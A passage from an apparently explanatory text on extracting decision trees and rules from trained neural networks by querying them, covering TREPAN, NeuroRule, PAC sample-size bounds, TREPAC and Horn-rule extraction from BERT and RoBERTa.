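| At least 1 of: high debt, low income | 148 of 680 | 2 of 320 | 0.08 |
| At least 2 of: high debt, low income | 102 of 120 | 48 of 880 | 0.27 |
| At least 2 of: high debt, low income, new job | 140 of 176 | 10 of 824 | 0.40 |

The two-of-three test wins, and the tree becomes:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
   yes -> refuse
   no  -> At least 2 of: high debt, low income, new job?
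             yes -> refuse
             no  -> approve
```

The new leaves are wrong on 36 + 10 = 46 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 150 for the old leaf. Fidelity for the whole tree rises from 83.5% to 90.8%. TREPAN would next expand the leaf for applicants who missed a payment, because that leaf now has the highest score, 0.060. A tree that could check only one condition per test would need five tests to express the two-of-three test.

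Widening can start from the wrong condition, because "income of 60,000 or less" and "income above 60,000" divide the applicants in the same way and so have the same gain. Only low income belongs in the test above, so TREPAN keeps the two best candidates at each stage instead of one. With many candidates, some additions will bring a tiny gain by chance, so TREPAN rejects an addition unless it divides the applicants in a significantly different way. Afterwards, it drops any condition the test doesn't need.

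A leaf is finished when nearly all inputs that reach it get the same answer from the model. If every answer so far has been the same, TREPAN continues querying until it has seen

z²·(1 − ε)/ε

inputs, where ε is the share of other answers that the analyst will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 inputs. If one of them gets a different answer, the leaf stays open. This check concerns a single leaf, and a guarantee for the whole surrogate needs a separate argument about sample size.

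TREPAN keeps its trees readable mainly by limiting the number of internal nodes. It adds one test at a time, producing a series of trees, each slightly larger than the last. In Craven's later experiments, it set aside a tenth of the training data and returned the tree that agreed best with the network on those examples. Finally, it merges any branches that all lead to the same answer.

### Where the queries come from

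An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it goes deeper, because every test divides the examples. With 303 heart patients and even splits, only about 19 reach each node after four levels, and a test chosen from 19 patients may reflect little more than chance. TREPAN avoids this by adding examples at every node, so the last test in the tree is chosen from as many cases as the first.

TREPAN concentrates its made-up inputs on those that are likely to occur, because a small tree usually can't describe a network well everywhere. It estimates the distribution of each feature from the training data. For a category such as type of employment, it uses the observed frequencies. For a number such as income, it places a narrow bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves together. The simplest alternative is to draw every value uniformly from its range, which Craven considers reasonable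 for an analyst who wants the same fidelity everywhere.

TREPAN then draws each feature separately, subject to the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the node. If the path requires high debt, it draws only from the high part of the debt distribution. This is much more efficient than drawing from the whole distribution and discarding inputs that don't reach the node. If only one applicant in 1,000 reaches the node, discarding the rest would take about a million draws to find 1,000 that do.

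An m-of-n test on the path makes drawing queries harder, because there are several ways to satisfy it. Craven gives an example with a number x1 between 0 and 1 and a yes/no input x2, both evenly distributed. The path requires that x1 is above 0.4, and that x1 is below 0.6 or x2 is true, or both. When x1 is above 0.4, the chance that it is below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that x2 is true is 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to enforce, with probabilities in the same proportion (2/5 for x1 and 3/5 for x2), and draws the rest at random. This is quick but slightly inexact. It makes x2 true in 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 80% of queries, while exact sampling would make it true in 75%.

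TREPAN also never uses a feature in more than one m-of-n test on the same path, because otherwise finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be NP-hard.

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, which ignores the links between features, so it may query the network about a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. To reduce this problem, it uses distributions estimated from the examples that reach a node if these differ significantly from the distributions higher in the tree.

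Craven tested these choices on six tasks by changing one part of TREPAN at a time. Re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes made almost no difference to fidelity. Uniform sampling gave considerably worse trees on three tasks. Leaving out the made-up inputs lowered fidelity on three tasks and made little difference on two, one of which had so much training data that extra queries hardly mattered. On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, leaving them out raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%, probably because they were unrealistic. Extra queries therefore help only if they resemble the inputs on which the analyst will judge the tree.

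### Early results

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik report the first experiments with TREPAN, from 1995, on four datasets: patients with and without heart disease, DNA sequences that may contain a promoter (a site where the reading of a gene begins), DNA sequences that may code for a protein, and the voting records of members of the US Congress. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test in its tree, which could have at most 15 internal nodes. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree learner that used the true labels and no network.

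| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
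| Conditions in all tests, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| Conditions in all tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, even though TREPAN learned from a network's imperfect answers and C4.5 learned from the true labels. The difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters dataset. TREPAN had far more labeled cases to learn from, and the network had already generalised from the data better than the tree learners could. TREPAN's m-of-n tests don't fully explain its advantage, because it also beat ID2-of-3, which uses such tests but learns from the true labels.

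The trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's on every dataset, but only the protein-coding tree had fewer conditions in total, so they were not always easier to read. The promoter tree had the lowest fidelity. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving weight to many of the 57 inputs, which a small tree can't do. The promoter tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on 14.3% of cases, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that a tree imitates a network.

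Craven says in his thesis that he chose datasets on which networks outperform trees, since extraction makes most sense there. The advantage over C4.5 may therefore not carry over to other data. Fidelity on the six tasks ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%, with at least 10,000 cases per node and up to 31 internal nodes. In the telephone task, the target was the combined output of 20 networks.

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built without rule extraction in mind. One controlled four elevators in a simulated ten-story building by choosing whether a car should stop or continue. A tree with only four tests agreed with the network about 90% of the time, and this rate hardly changed under different traffic patterns. Most disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally.

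The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. TREPAN's tree had five tests and a fidelity of only about 80%, but trading on its predictions earned nearly the same profits as trading on the network's. Craven suggests that the tree captured the network's strong predictions and missed small fluctuations around zero. A fidelity score weights disagreements on borderline and clear cases equally, so it can understate how useful a surrogate is for some purposes.

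### What a node costs

The running time for expanding one node grows at most in proportion to m²n³v², where m is the number of cases at the node, n is the number of features and v is the largest number of values that a category can take. (This m and n have nothing to do with those in "m-of-n".) The bound is the product of three factors in the search for a test:

- Measuring the gain of one test takes time of order mnv, because the algorithm checks up to nv conditions on each of m cases.
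- Each round of widening considers on the order of mn changes, because there are n features and up to m thresholds for each.
- There can be up to nv rounds, since a test may eventually include almost every value of every feature.

Drawing the cases takes less time than this. The bound grows eightfold if the number of features doubles and fourfold if the number of cases doubles. Without m-of-n tests, the time is only of order dm²n, where d is the depth of the node.

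The formula does not include the number of units in the network. Craven treats the time for one query as constant, so the network's size affects the total time only through how long each query takes. A network with W weights adds time of order mW per node, because each of the m cases needs at most one run. By contrast, unit-by-unit extraction has to describe every unit, and an exact tree can double in size with each unit added.

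Querying the networks of the 1990s already took little computation. A tree with 31 internal nodes has 63 nodes including the leaves, so using 10,000 cases at each node requires at most 630,000 queries. The groups of networks in the telephone task had 10,839 weights and biases on average. Running one group 630,000 times takes about seven billion multiplications, which a present-day laptop can do in seconds.

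This is the number of queries needed to build a tree of a given size, not to reach a given fidelity. A larger network may compute something more complicated, and a tree with 31 tests will then fit it less well, however many queries the analyst makes.

### A better model of the data

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a tree learner that also samples actively, drawing new inputs for each node that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. Each test in the tree is a single condition, which makes these constraints easy to satisfy. The main improvement over TREPAN is the distribution used for sampling, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training data. The learner picks a cluster and draws each feature from it independently, but the clusters together can represent links between features, such as age and years in a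 job.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, another standard tree learner, on twelve combinations of dataset and model. Their trees had higher fidelity in all twelve, though sometimes only slightly. For a model that predicts prostate cancer, fidelity was 0.900 for their trees and 0.818 for CART's, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false positives. The new trees were also more stable than those from an older method that draws from the whole distribution and discards unsuitable inputs. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same model with 20,000 samples, 67% of corresponding nodes had identical tests, compared with 25% for the older method. The comparison did not include TREPAN, so it is unclear how much the better distribution contributes.

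Their main example was a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes from medical records. The extracted tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data supported this, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. Anyone who used the model to decide who needs help would therefore overlook people who need it. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.24, but this kind of analysis is meant to reveal such mistakes.

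The researchers also tested readability directly, on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about the diabetes model using either an extracted tree or an ordered list of rules. They did better with the tree even though it was much larger, so size is a doubtful measure of readability when surrogates have different forms. When asked which parts of the surrogate mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list.

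Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree approaches the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. But even that tree may imitate the model poorly if its size limit is too small.

Researchers still use trees in this way. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) takes a neural network that selects which measurements to take next in a study and replaces it with one shallow tree per measurement period. Researchers can follow the trees by hand and print them in the study's protocol.

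### Evolving a set of rules

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) learns rules from a network's answers. Each rule joins conditions with "and" and casts a weighted vote for a class. A condition compares a feature, possibly multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, with a threshold or another feature. To classify a patient, the method adds up the votes of all the rules that apply, or uses a default rule if none do.

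NeuroRule starts with a population of 100 rule sets and changes it over 200 generations. In each generation, it combines parts of successful rule sets and randomly adds, removes or alters rules and conditions. A rule set is successful if it agrees with the network on a large share of the examples, so the search maximises fidelity. The network needs to label each example only once, because every rule set can be compared with the same labels. Unlike TREPAN, NeuroRule does not choose new queries as it learns.

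When fidelity was the only objective, the rule sets became too long to read. The researchers therefore added a second objective, conciseness, measured by the total number of conditions. The algorithm favours a rule set if any more faithful one has more conditions and any one with fewer conditions is less faithful.

They tested NeuroRule on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each dataset, they trained a network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the distribution and held out those with extreme values. They also tried evolving rules from random inputs within each feature's range instead of the original data. The results below are averages over ten runs, with the middle 80% of the data used for training. The accuracy figures for rules come from runs without the conciseness objective.

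| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy on usual patients* | | | |
| Network | 100.0% | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| Rules from original data | 94.7% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Rules from random inputs | 92.7% | 83.5% | 69.1% |
| *Accuracy on unusual patients* | | | |
| Network | 75.9% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Rules from original data | 90.9% | 82.9% | 70.0% |
| Rules from random inputs | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
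| *Number of conditions* | | | |
| Fidelity objective only | 38.6 | 132.4 | 102.9 |
| With conciseness objective | 1.5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The conciseness objective made the rule sets much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues tested three ways of dividing each dataset, which gives 18 comparisons of accuracy with and without this objective. Accuracy was higher with it in eight, lower in nine and the same in one, and the difference was never more than 2.3 percentage points.

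In 15 of 18 comparisons, rules evolved from the network's answers were also more accurate than rules evolved the same way from the true labels. This agrees with the TREPAN results, and the researchers likewise suggest that the network smooths out noise in the data.

But the tables in *NeuroRule* give accuracy, not fidelity, which makes it hard to judge how well the rules describe the networks. The two are the same only where the network is always right, as it was on the usual breast cancer patients, so fidelity there was 94.7%. For the usual diabetes patients, accuracies of 74.9% and 72.0% mean that fidelity could be anywhere from about 47% to 97%.

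On unusual patients, the rules learned from the original data were more accurate than the network in seven of nine cases. Kodavanti and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules capture general principles. This is good for someone who wants accurate predictions, but it also means the rules don't match the network on those patients. For unusual breast cancer patients, the gap in accuracy is 15 percentage points, so the rules must disagree with the network on at least 15% of them. A doctor who read the rules to find out how the network treats such patients would miss many of its mistakes. Adding unusual inputs labeled by the network to the examples might have produced rules that describe the network better, though they would probably predict less accurately.

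Evolving rules from random inputs lowered accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points. Kodavanti and colleagues explain that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules now imitate it there too. Craven found something similar with uniform sampling. The experiment shows that extraction can work without the original examples. However, it still used the original range of every feature, which an outsider might have to guess. The researchers also drew only as many random inputs as there were original examples, although the network could have labeled many more with little extra computation.

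## How many queries are needed for a given fidelity?

TREPAN's running time depends on the size of the tree, which is a poor predictor of the tree's fidelity. Learning theory relates the number of queries directly to fidelity. The simplest result applies to a finished surrogate.

### Checking a finished surrogate

Suppose an analyst has a tree that imitates the bank's network, and wants to know whether the two disagree on more than a share ε of applicants. The analyst draws m applicants at random, runs both models on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true share of disagreements were above ε, each applicant would have produced agreement with a probability below 1 − ε. The chance of m agreements in a row would then be at most

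(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

This is no more than δ once

m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 2.996/0.01, or 300 queries. A tree with fidelity below 99% would pass this test at most 5% of the time. A larger sample can give the same assurance while allowing up to one disagreement in 473 queries, or up to two in 628.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network, the number of inputs or the size of the tree, so a network with a billion weights needs the same 300 queries as a perceptron with five. TREPAN checks a finished leaf with a similar test, but its formula uses an approximation that slightly underestimates the number of queries needed. For ε = 5%, it requires 52 matching answers, which give about 93% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 59.

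Like any fidelity score, the result holds only for the query distribution. If 1% of applicants are over 80, a tree with 99% fidelity may disagree with the model on all of them. An artificial distribution can make the guarantee almost useless. *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) describes an animal dataset in which the number of legs takes six values and the type of animal takes seven. Encoding these as 13 yes/no features gives 8,192 combinations, of which only 42 (0.5%) give an animal exactly one number of legs and one type. If the target rejects all the other combinations, a surrogate that rejects every input has a fidelity of about 99.5% or more under uniform sampling.

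The queries must also be new. If the analyst built the tree from the same 300 applicants, agreement on them may only show that the tree fits those applicants.

### Choosing one surrogate from many

If 1,000 candidate trees each disagree with the network on 2% of applicants, each tree has a 13% chance of matching the network on all 100 random queries. On average, about 133 of them will do so, and an analyst who searches for a tree that fits the sample will easily find one.

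The remedy is to make the sample large enough that probably no bad candidate fits it. Let H be the hypothesis class and |H| the number of surrogates in it. One surrogate with a disagreement above ε fits all m answers with probability at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance that any bad surrogate in H fits is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

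m ≥ (1/ε)·ln(|H|/δ).

The logarithm keeps the price low even for very large classes. With 20 yes/no inputs, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives:

| Hypothesis class | Surrogates in the class | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One finished surrogate | 1 | 300 |
| "And" rules | 3.5×10⁹ | 2,497 |
| Trees with at most 15 internal nodes | At most 2.1×10³¹ | 7,511 |
| All yes/no functions | 2^1,048,576 | About 73 million |

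The figure for trees is the number of possible shapes for a tree with 15 internal nodes (9,694,845), multiplied by the number of ways to choose a test for each node (20¹⁵) and an answer for each of the 16 leaves (2¹⁶). This count also covers smaller trees, because they can be expanded to this size by adding tests that don't change their answers. The last row shows why the analyst has to restrict the class. There are only 1,048,576 possible inputs, so trying all of them would take far fewer queries than the bound.

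The bound covers every surrogate in H that fits the sample, but it does not ensure that H contains one. Standard PAC learning assumes that the target belongs to H. This is a strong assumption for rule extraction, since few networks compute exactly the same function as a tree with 15 tests.

The bound also requires independent draws from the distribution on which fidelity is measured. Craven points out that TREPAN draws its queries from an estimate of that distribution, so PAC guarantees do not strictly apply to it. An analyst who wants the guarantee needs records of several thousand real applicants, but not their outcomes, because the network provides the labels. Many organisations have plenty of this unlabeled data.

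The bound limits the number of queries, not the computing time. Finding a tree that fits the sample may take far too long even when the sample is small.

### When no surrogate fits exactly

Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption that the target belongs to the surrogate class H. The goal is a surrogate whose disagreement with the target is at most ε worse than that of the best surrogate in H. Craven considers this the right measure of success for rule extraction, because the analyst deliberately restricts the class to keep the result readable. For example, the analyst might want the most faithful tree with at most five nodes.

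The usual derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples. For a single surrogate, the disagreement in the sample differs from the true disagreement by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up these chances over the class gives

m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ).

With a sample of this size, every surrogate's measured disagreement is probably within ε/2 of its true value. If so, the surrogate with the lowest measured disagreement is at most ε worse than the true best, because the measurement errors for the two add up to at most ε.

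Dividing by ε² instead of ε makes the sample much larger. For trees with at most 15 internal nodes, ε = 1% requires about 1.5 million queries instead of 7,511, and ε = 5% requires about 61,000 instead of 1,503. Distinguishing a tree that disagrees with the network on 10% of applicants from one that disagrees on 11% takes more data than noticing that a tree disagrees at all. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the best tree in the class, which may itself imitate the network poorly.

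Finding that best tree also takes a lot of computation. Craven describes T2, an algorithm from 1995 that finds the best tree with two levels of tests. Its extension to d levels takes time of order nᵈ·mᵈ⁻¹·log m for n features and m examples. Each further level therefore multiplies the time by about nm, which is 20,000 for 20 features and 1,000 examples. Two levels are often too few. When T2's inventors compared it with C4.5 as an ordinary learner on 15 datasets, T2 was more accurate on only five.

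### TREPAC, a tree learner with a guarantee

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, take a middle course. They keep the assumption that the target belongs to the class but let the surrogate disagree with up to k of the m answers in the sample. Their algorithm, TREPAC, works as follows:

1. Draw m inputs at random and query the target model on each.
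2. Start with a single node and put it in a queue.
3. Take the next node from the queue. Using the examples that reach it, choose the test that leaves the least mixture of answers, and add two leaves below it.
4. Put a new leaf in the queue if it misclassifies more than k/(s + 1) examples, where s is the largest number of internal nodes allowed.
5. Stop when the tree disagrees with at most k answers, the queue is empty, or the tree has s internal nodes.

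The threshold in step 4 works because a tree with s internal nodes has s + 1 leaves. If no leaf exceeds its allowance, the tree disagrees with at most k answers. If TREPAC reaches the size limit with more than k disagreements, the tree has no guarantee.

Unlike TREPAN, TREPAC never draws extra queries for a particular node. Doing so would change the distribution of the sample, and Ozaki and colleagues leave adapting the theory to this case for future work.

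The sample has to be large enough that probably no bad tree gets k or fewer disagreements. A tree that disagrees with the target on a share ε of inputs has this much luck with probability Pr[Bin(m, ε) ≤ k], where Bin(m, ε) stands for the number of disagreements in m independent queries. The same addition over the class as before gives the condition

|H|·Pr[Bin(m, ε) ≤ k] ≤ δ.

A computer can find the smallest suitable m in an instant. Ozaki and colleagues instead derive an explicit formula:

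m ≥ (1/ε)·[ln(|H|·(k + 1)·ε¹⁻ᵏ/δ) + k] + k, with m at least k/ε.

Their proof contains a mistake. It requires m to exceed an expression that itself contains m, then replaces the m in the expression with k/ε, the smallest value allowed. This makes the expression smaller, so a sample that satisfies the new requirement may fail the original one.

Because of this mistake, the formula can give too few queries. For 3.5 billion surrogates, ε = 1%, δ = 5% and k = 1, it gives 2,668. The left side of the exact condition is then 0.22, but it should be at most 0.05. If the surrogates make their errors independently, the chance that a bad one passes is about 20%, so the theorem is false as stated. About 2,820 queries satisfy the exact condition, only about 150 more than the formula gives.

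The sample sizes in the paper's experiments are less affected because ε is 20% and δ is 10%. For k = 5 and |H| = 3²², the formula gives 204 queries, and the left side of the exact condition is only about 0.002. All 16 sample sizes in the paper pass this check, assuming the paper's count of trees is correct.

That count is also doubtful. For trees with n internal nodes and 22 features, Ozaki and colleagues put |H| at n²², whereas counting shapes, tests and leaf answers as above gives a different number:

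| Internal nodes | 3 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees according to the paper | 3.1×10¹⁰ | 1.3×10¹⁷ | 1.0×10²² | 4.1×10²⁷ |
| Shapes × tests × leaf answers | 8.5×10⁵ | 1.9×10¹² | 9.1×10²⁰ | 3.6×10³⁸ |
| Queries, k = 0 | 124 | 201 | 257 | 321 |
| Queries, k = 5 | 204 | 280 | 336 | 401 |
| Queries, k = 10 | 277 | 353 | 409 | 474 |
| Queries, k = 15 | 349 | 425 | 481 | 546 |

For trees with up to ten internal nodes, the paper's count is too high, so it leads to more queries than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. At 18 nodes, the count looks far too low. Many of the 3.6×10³⁸ possible trees compute the same function, so this figure is only an upper limit on the number of distinct functions, but a guarantee requires a count that is certain to be large enough. With 3.6×10³⁸ as the count, none of the four sample sizes for 18 nodes satisfies the exact condition. Even k = 0 would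 require 409 queries instead of 321.

### Which pronoun goes with which job?

Ozaki and colleagues tested TREPAC on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in a missing word. The sentences had the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the tree had to predict whether the model would fill the blank with "he" or "she". The five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations make 22 yes/no features but only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences.

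The trees split mostly on occupation. In a count of the most common rules across all the trees, "if the person is a nurse, then she" made up half. Rules that gave "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers made up another 46%, and rules that gave "she" for fashion designers and dancers made up the remaining 4%.

With so few sentences, the researchers could compare each tree with the language model on all of them. For trees with ten internal nodes, learned from 409 queries, the averages over ten runs were:

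| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the sample | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Disagreement on all 360 sentences | 4.0% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Time for queries | 655 s | 1,276 s | 652 s | 1,288 s |

The trees were much better than the guarantee required. With ε = 20%, the guarantee would have allowed 72 wrong sentences, and the worst average was about 20 wrong sentences. Disagreement was higher on the full set because 409 independent draws include only about 245 different sentences.

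Building a tree took less than a millisecond, so nearly all the time went into queries. The paper's appendix lists query times of 194 to 1,708 seconds per sample, but the main text gives 85 to 510 seconds.

In six of the 16 settings, the sample is larger than the full set of 360 sentences, so querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and given an exact answer, with no ε or δ. At the speeds in the table, this would take about ten minutes for a base model and 19 for a large one. The study is therefore more useful as a test of the method than as an example of a problem that requires it.

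A separate check would also have needed fewer queries than a guarantee for the whole class. For the same ε and δ, the analyst can test a finished tree on 25 new queries and accept it if it disagrees with the black box on at most two. This check doesn't depend on the number of possible trees, so the doubts about |H| don't affect it. But if the analyst keeps testing new trees until one passes, the chance of accepting a bad tree by luck grows with each attempt.

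### Equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a procedure for such repeated checks. It studies learners that can ask other kinds of questions besides membership queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the description and the target disagree.

Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A learner might propose "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". A possible counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, since the first hand fits the description but loses.

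Counterexamples help the learner by showing where its description is wrong, but nobody can reliably supply them for a neural network. Confirming that a surrogate agrees with the network everywhere is at least as hard as checking a rule exactly, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Angluin therefore replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs. If the proposal and the target disagree on one of them, that input serves as the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops and returns the proposal. The i-th batch contains

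qᵢ = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

inputs, rounded up. A bad proposal survives the i-th batch with probability at most e^(−εqᵢ) ≤ δ/2ⁱ. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, so the result is probably approximately correct however many proposals the learner makes.

The size of the hypothesis class does not appear in this formula, because the learner tests each proposal on inputs drawn after the proposal was made. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) extracted rules from a network with 204 yes/no inputs, which they had trained on artificial examples based on the records of 165 liver cancer patients. They estimated that the number of possible rule sets of the kind they used is 2 to the power of about 1.4×10⁶⁰. The bound that depends on class size would require more than 10⁶⁰ queries for any ε, whereas a first batch under this formula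 contains 369 queries for ε = 1% and δ = 5%.

Later batches are larger, and Yarullin and Obiedkov show that they can grow much more slowly than in Angluin's version. The chances of failure only have to add up to δ, so one can allow δ/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th batch instead of δ/2ⁱ. The batch size then grows with the logarithm of i:

| Batch | Angluin's size | With δ/(i(i + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 369 | 369 |
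| 10th | 993 | 770 |
| 100th | 7,232 | 1,222 |
| First 100 together | About 380,000 | About 103,000 |

These are upper limits, since a batch can end as soon as it produces a counterexample.

Random counterexamples may even be better than those an expert would pick. In the worst case, the number of equivalence queries a learner needs is proportional to the number of possible descriptions. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) prove in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that if counterexamples are drawn at random from a known distribution, a learner can identify the right one of N descriptions with an average of at most log₂ N queries. For the 2.1×10³¹ trees above, this is about 104 queries. The result does not bound the computation needed to choose each proposal.

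### Learning Horn rules from a language model

Before the TREPAC study, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) used simulated equivalence queries on the same four language models in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*. They extracted Horn rules, which join conditions with "and", contain no negated conditions and have a single conclusion. That conclusion may be that the conditions cannot all be true together, as in "if nurse and male, then impossible".

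Their method adapts a 1992 algorithm by Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt. The algorithm starts with no rules, so it accepts every input. Suppose the target rejects a male nurse born after 1970 in Africa and a male nurse born before 1875 in Europe. The algorithm keeps only what the two examples share, "male nurse", and uses a membership query to check whether the target rejects that too. If it does, one short rule covers both examples. When a counterexample shows that a rule excludes something the target accepts, the algorithm weakens or removes the rule. For n features and a target with r rules, this takes on the order of rn equivalence queries and r²n membership queries.

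The 1992 algorithm assumes that Horn rules can describe the target, which is unlikely for a neural network. Suppose a bank accepts an application if it has a guarantor or collateral, and rejects it if it has neither. No set of Horn rules can describe this policy, because Horn rules that accept two inputs must also accept the input that has only the features the two share. If they accept an application with only a guarantor and one with only collateral, they must also accept one with neither. On a target like this, the original algorithm may add and remove the same rules forever.

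Blum and colleagues solve this by remembering the accepted inputs. When a rejected input contains exactly the features that some accepted inputs share, the algorithm records it as an exception instead of looking for a Horn rule. It ends with the strongest set of Horn rules that the target obeys, known as the Horn envelope. The number of queries is reasonable with few exceptions but can grow exponentially with many. Blum and colleagues prove that learning the envelope quickly in all cases is as hard as quickly learning arbitrary logical formulas from the same two kinds of query.

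In the experiment, each input combined a birth period, a continent, one of ten occupations and a gender. The target accepted an input if the language model's pronoun matched the gender. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times per model at each limit of 50, 100 or 200 simulated equivalence queries. With a limit of 200, five rules appeared in every run for every model: they exclude male nurses and female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers.

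Some rules were more specific. In all ten runs on BERT-large, the algorithm found "if lawyer and female, then Australia", which means the model chose "she" for lawyers only when the sentence mentioned Australia.

A run took about 70 minutes for a base model with 50 equivalence queries and up to 16 hours for a large one with 200. Ozaki and colleagues note that these rules have no PAC guarantee because the number of equivalence queries is limited. A run that reaches the limit ends before any proposal has passed a full batch.

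A complete table would have been possible here too, because the template produces only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, even with an "unknown" option for each attribute.

### Can queries make decision trees easy to learn?

Choosing inputs helps with computing time as well as sample size. According to Craven, nobody knew of an efficient way to learn decision trees in general from random examples alone. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler had found one in 1989 for trees of low rank over yes/no features, but its running time grows exponentially with the rank, which measures how bushy a tree is. A tree in which every test has at least one leaf directly below it has rank 1, while a full tree with ten levels of tests has rank 10.

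Nader Bshouty removed this restriction in 1993. He proved that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to learn any decision tree over yes/no features exactly, in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. Random batches can again replace the equivalence queries, so an analyst who can query the target on any input can get a PAC guarantee efficiently.

Craven explains why this does not solve the problem of rule extraction. Bshouty's algorithm returns a logical circuit with three layers of "and" and "or" instead of a tree, though such a circuit may still be fairly readable. It works only with discrete features. Most importantly, its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the target exactly. For a neural network, that tree may be extremely large even if a tree with ten tests would agree with the network on 95% of inputs, and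 the algorithm might not find that smaller tree.

### What the analyst gives up

Angluin gives an example in which approximate learning needs far fewer queries than exact learning. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs and rejects exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible applicants. An analyst who knows this may still need 1,048,575 queries to identify that applicant, because each query may rule out only one candidate. Equivalence queries do not help if every proposal must also name a single applicant. A PAC guarantee with ε = 1% and δ = 5% takes 1,686 random queries. If none of them finds the rejected applicant, the analyst may name anyone not yet tested.

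A few hundred queries can suffice, even though exact checking is so hard, only because the PAC bounds require less than exact extraction does. The rules must probably be right on most inputs from one distribution, rather than valid for every input.

If the three-condition rule for a perceptron with 50 inputs holds in all 300 randomly chosen settings we test, we can be 95% confident that it holds in at least 99% of the possible settings. Access to the weights would let us prove that it holds in all of them with a single addition.

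In Angluin's example, an analyst who guesses at random which untested applicant the network refuses will almost certainly be wrong. If all applicants are equally likely, the surrogate still has a fidelity above 99.999%, because it disagrees with the network on only two of them, the one the analyst named and the only one the network refuses.

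## When do a model's answers fail to reveal its rules?

The one refused applicant in Angluin's example is the simplest case of a rare exception. Suppose a model with 30 yes/no inputs follows the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job" for every combination of inputs except one. Under uniform sampling, the rule has a fidelity of 99.9999999%, because it is wrong on only one of the 2³⁰ combinations (about 1.07 billion).

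Finding this exception from queries alone can take nearly all 2³⁰ of them. Angluin proves bounds of this kind with an imaginary opponent who does not choose the exception in advance. The opponent answers each query as the rule predicts, which is always consistent with an exception among the untried inputs. An analyst who knows that there is exactly one exception can be sure where it is only after 2³⁰ − 1 queries, and one who doesn't know this has to try the last input too. Random queries do no better, since a million different queries have less than a 0.1% chance of including the exception.

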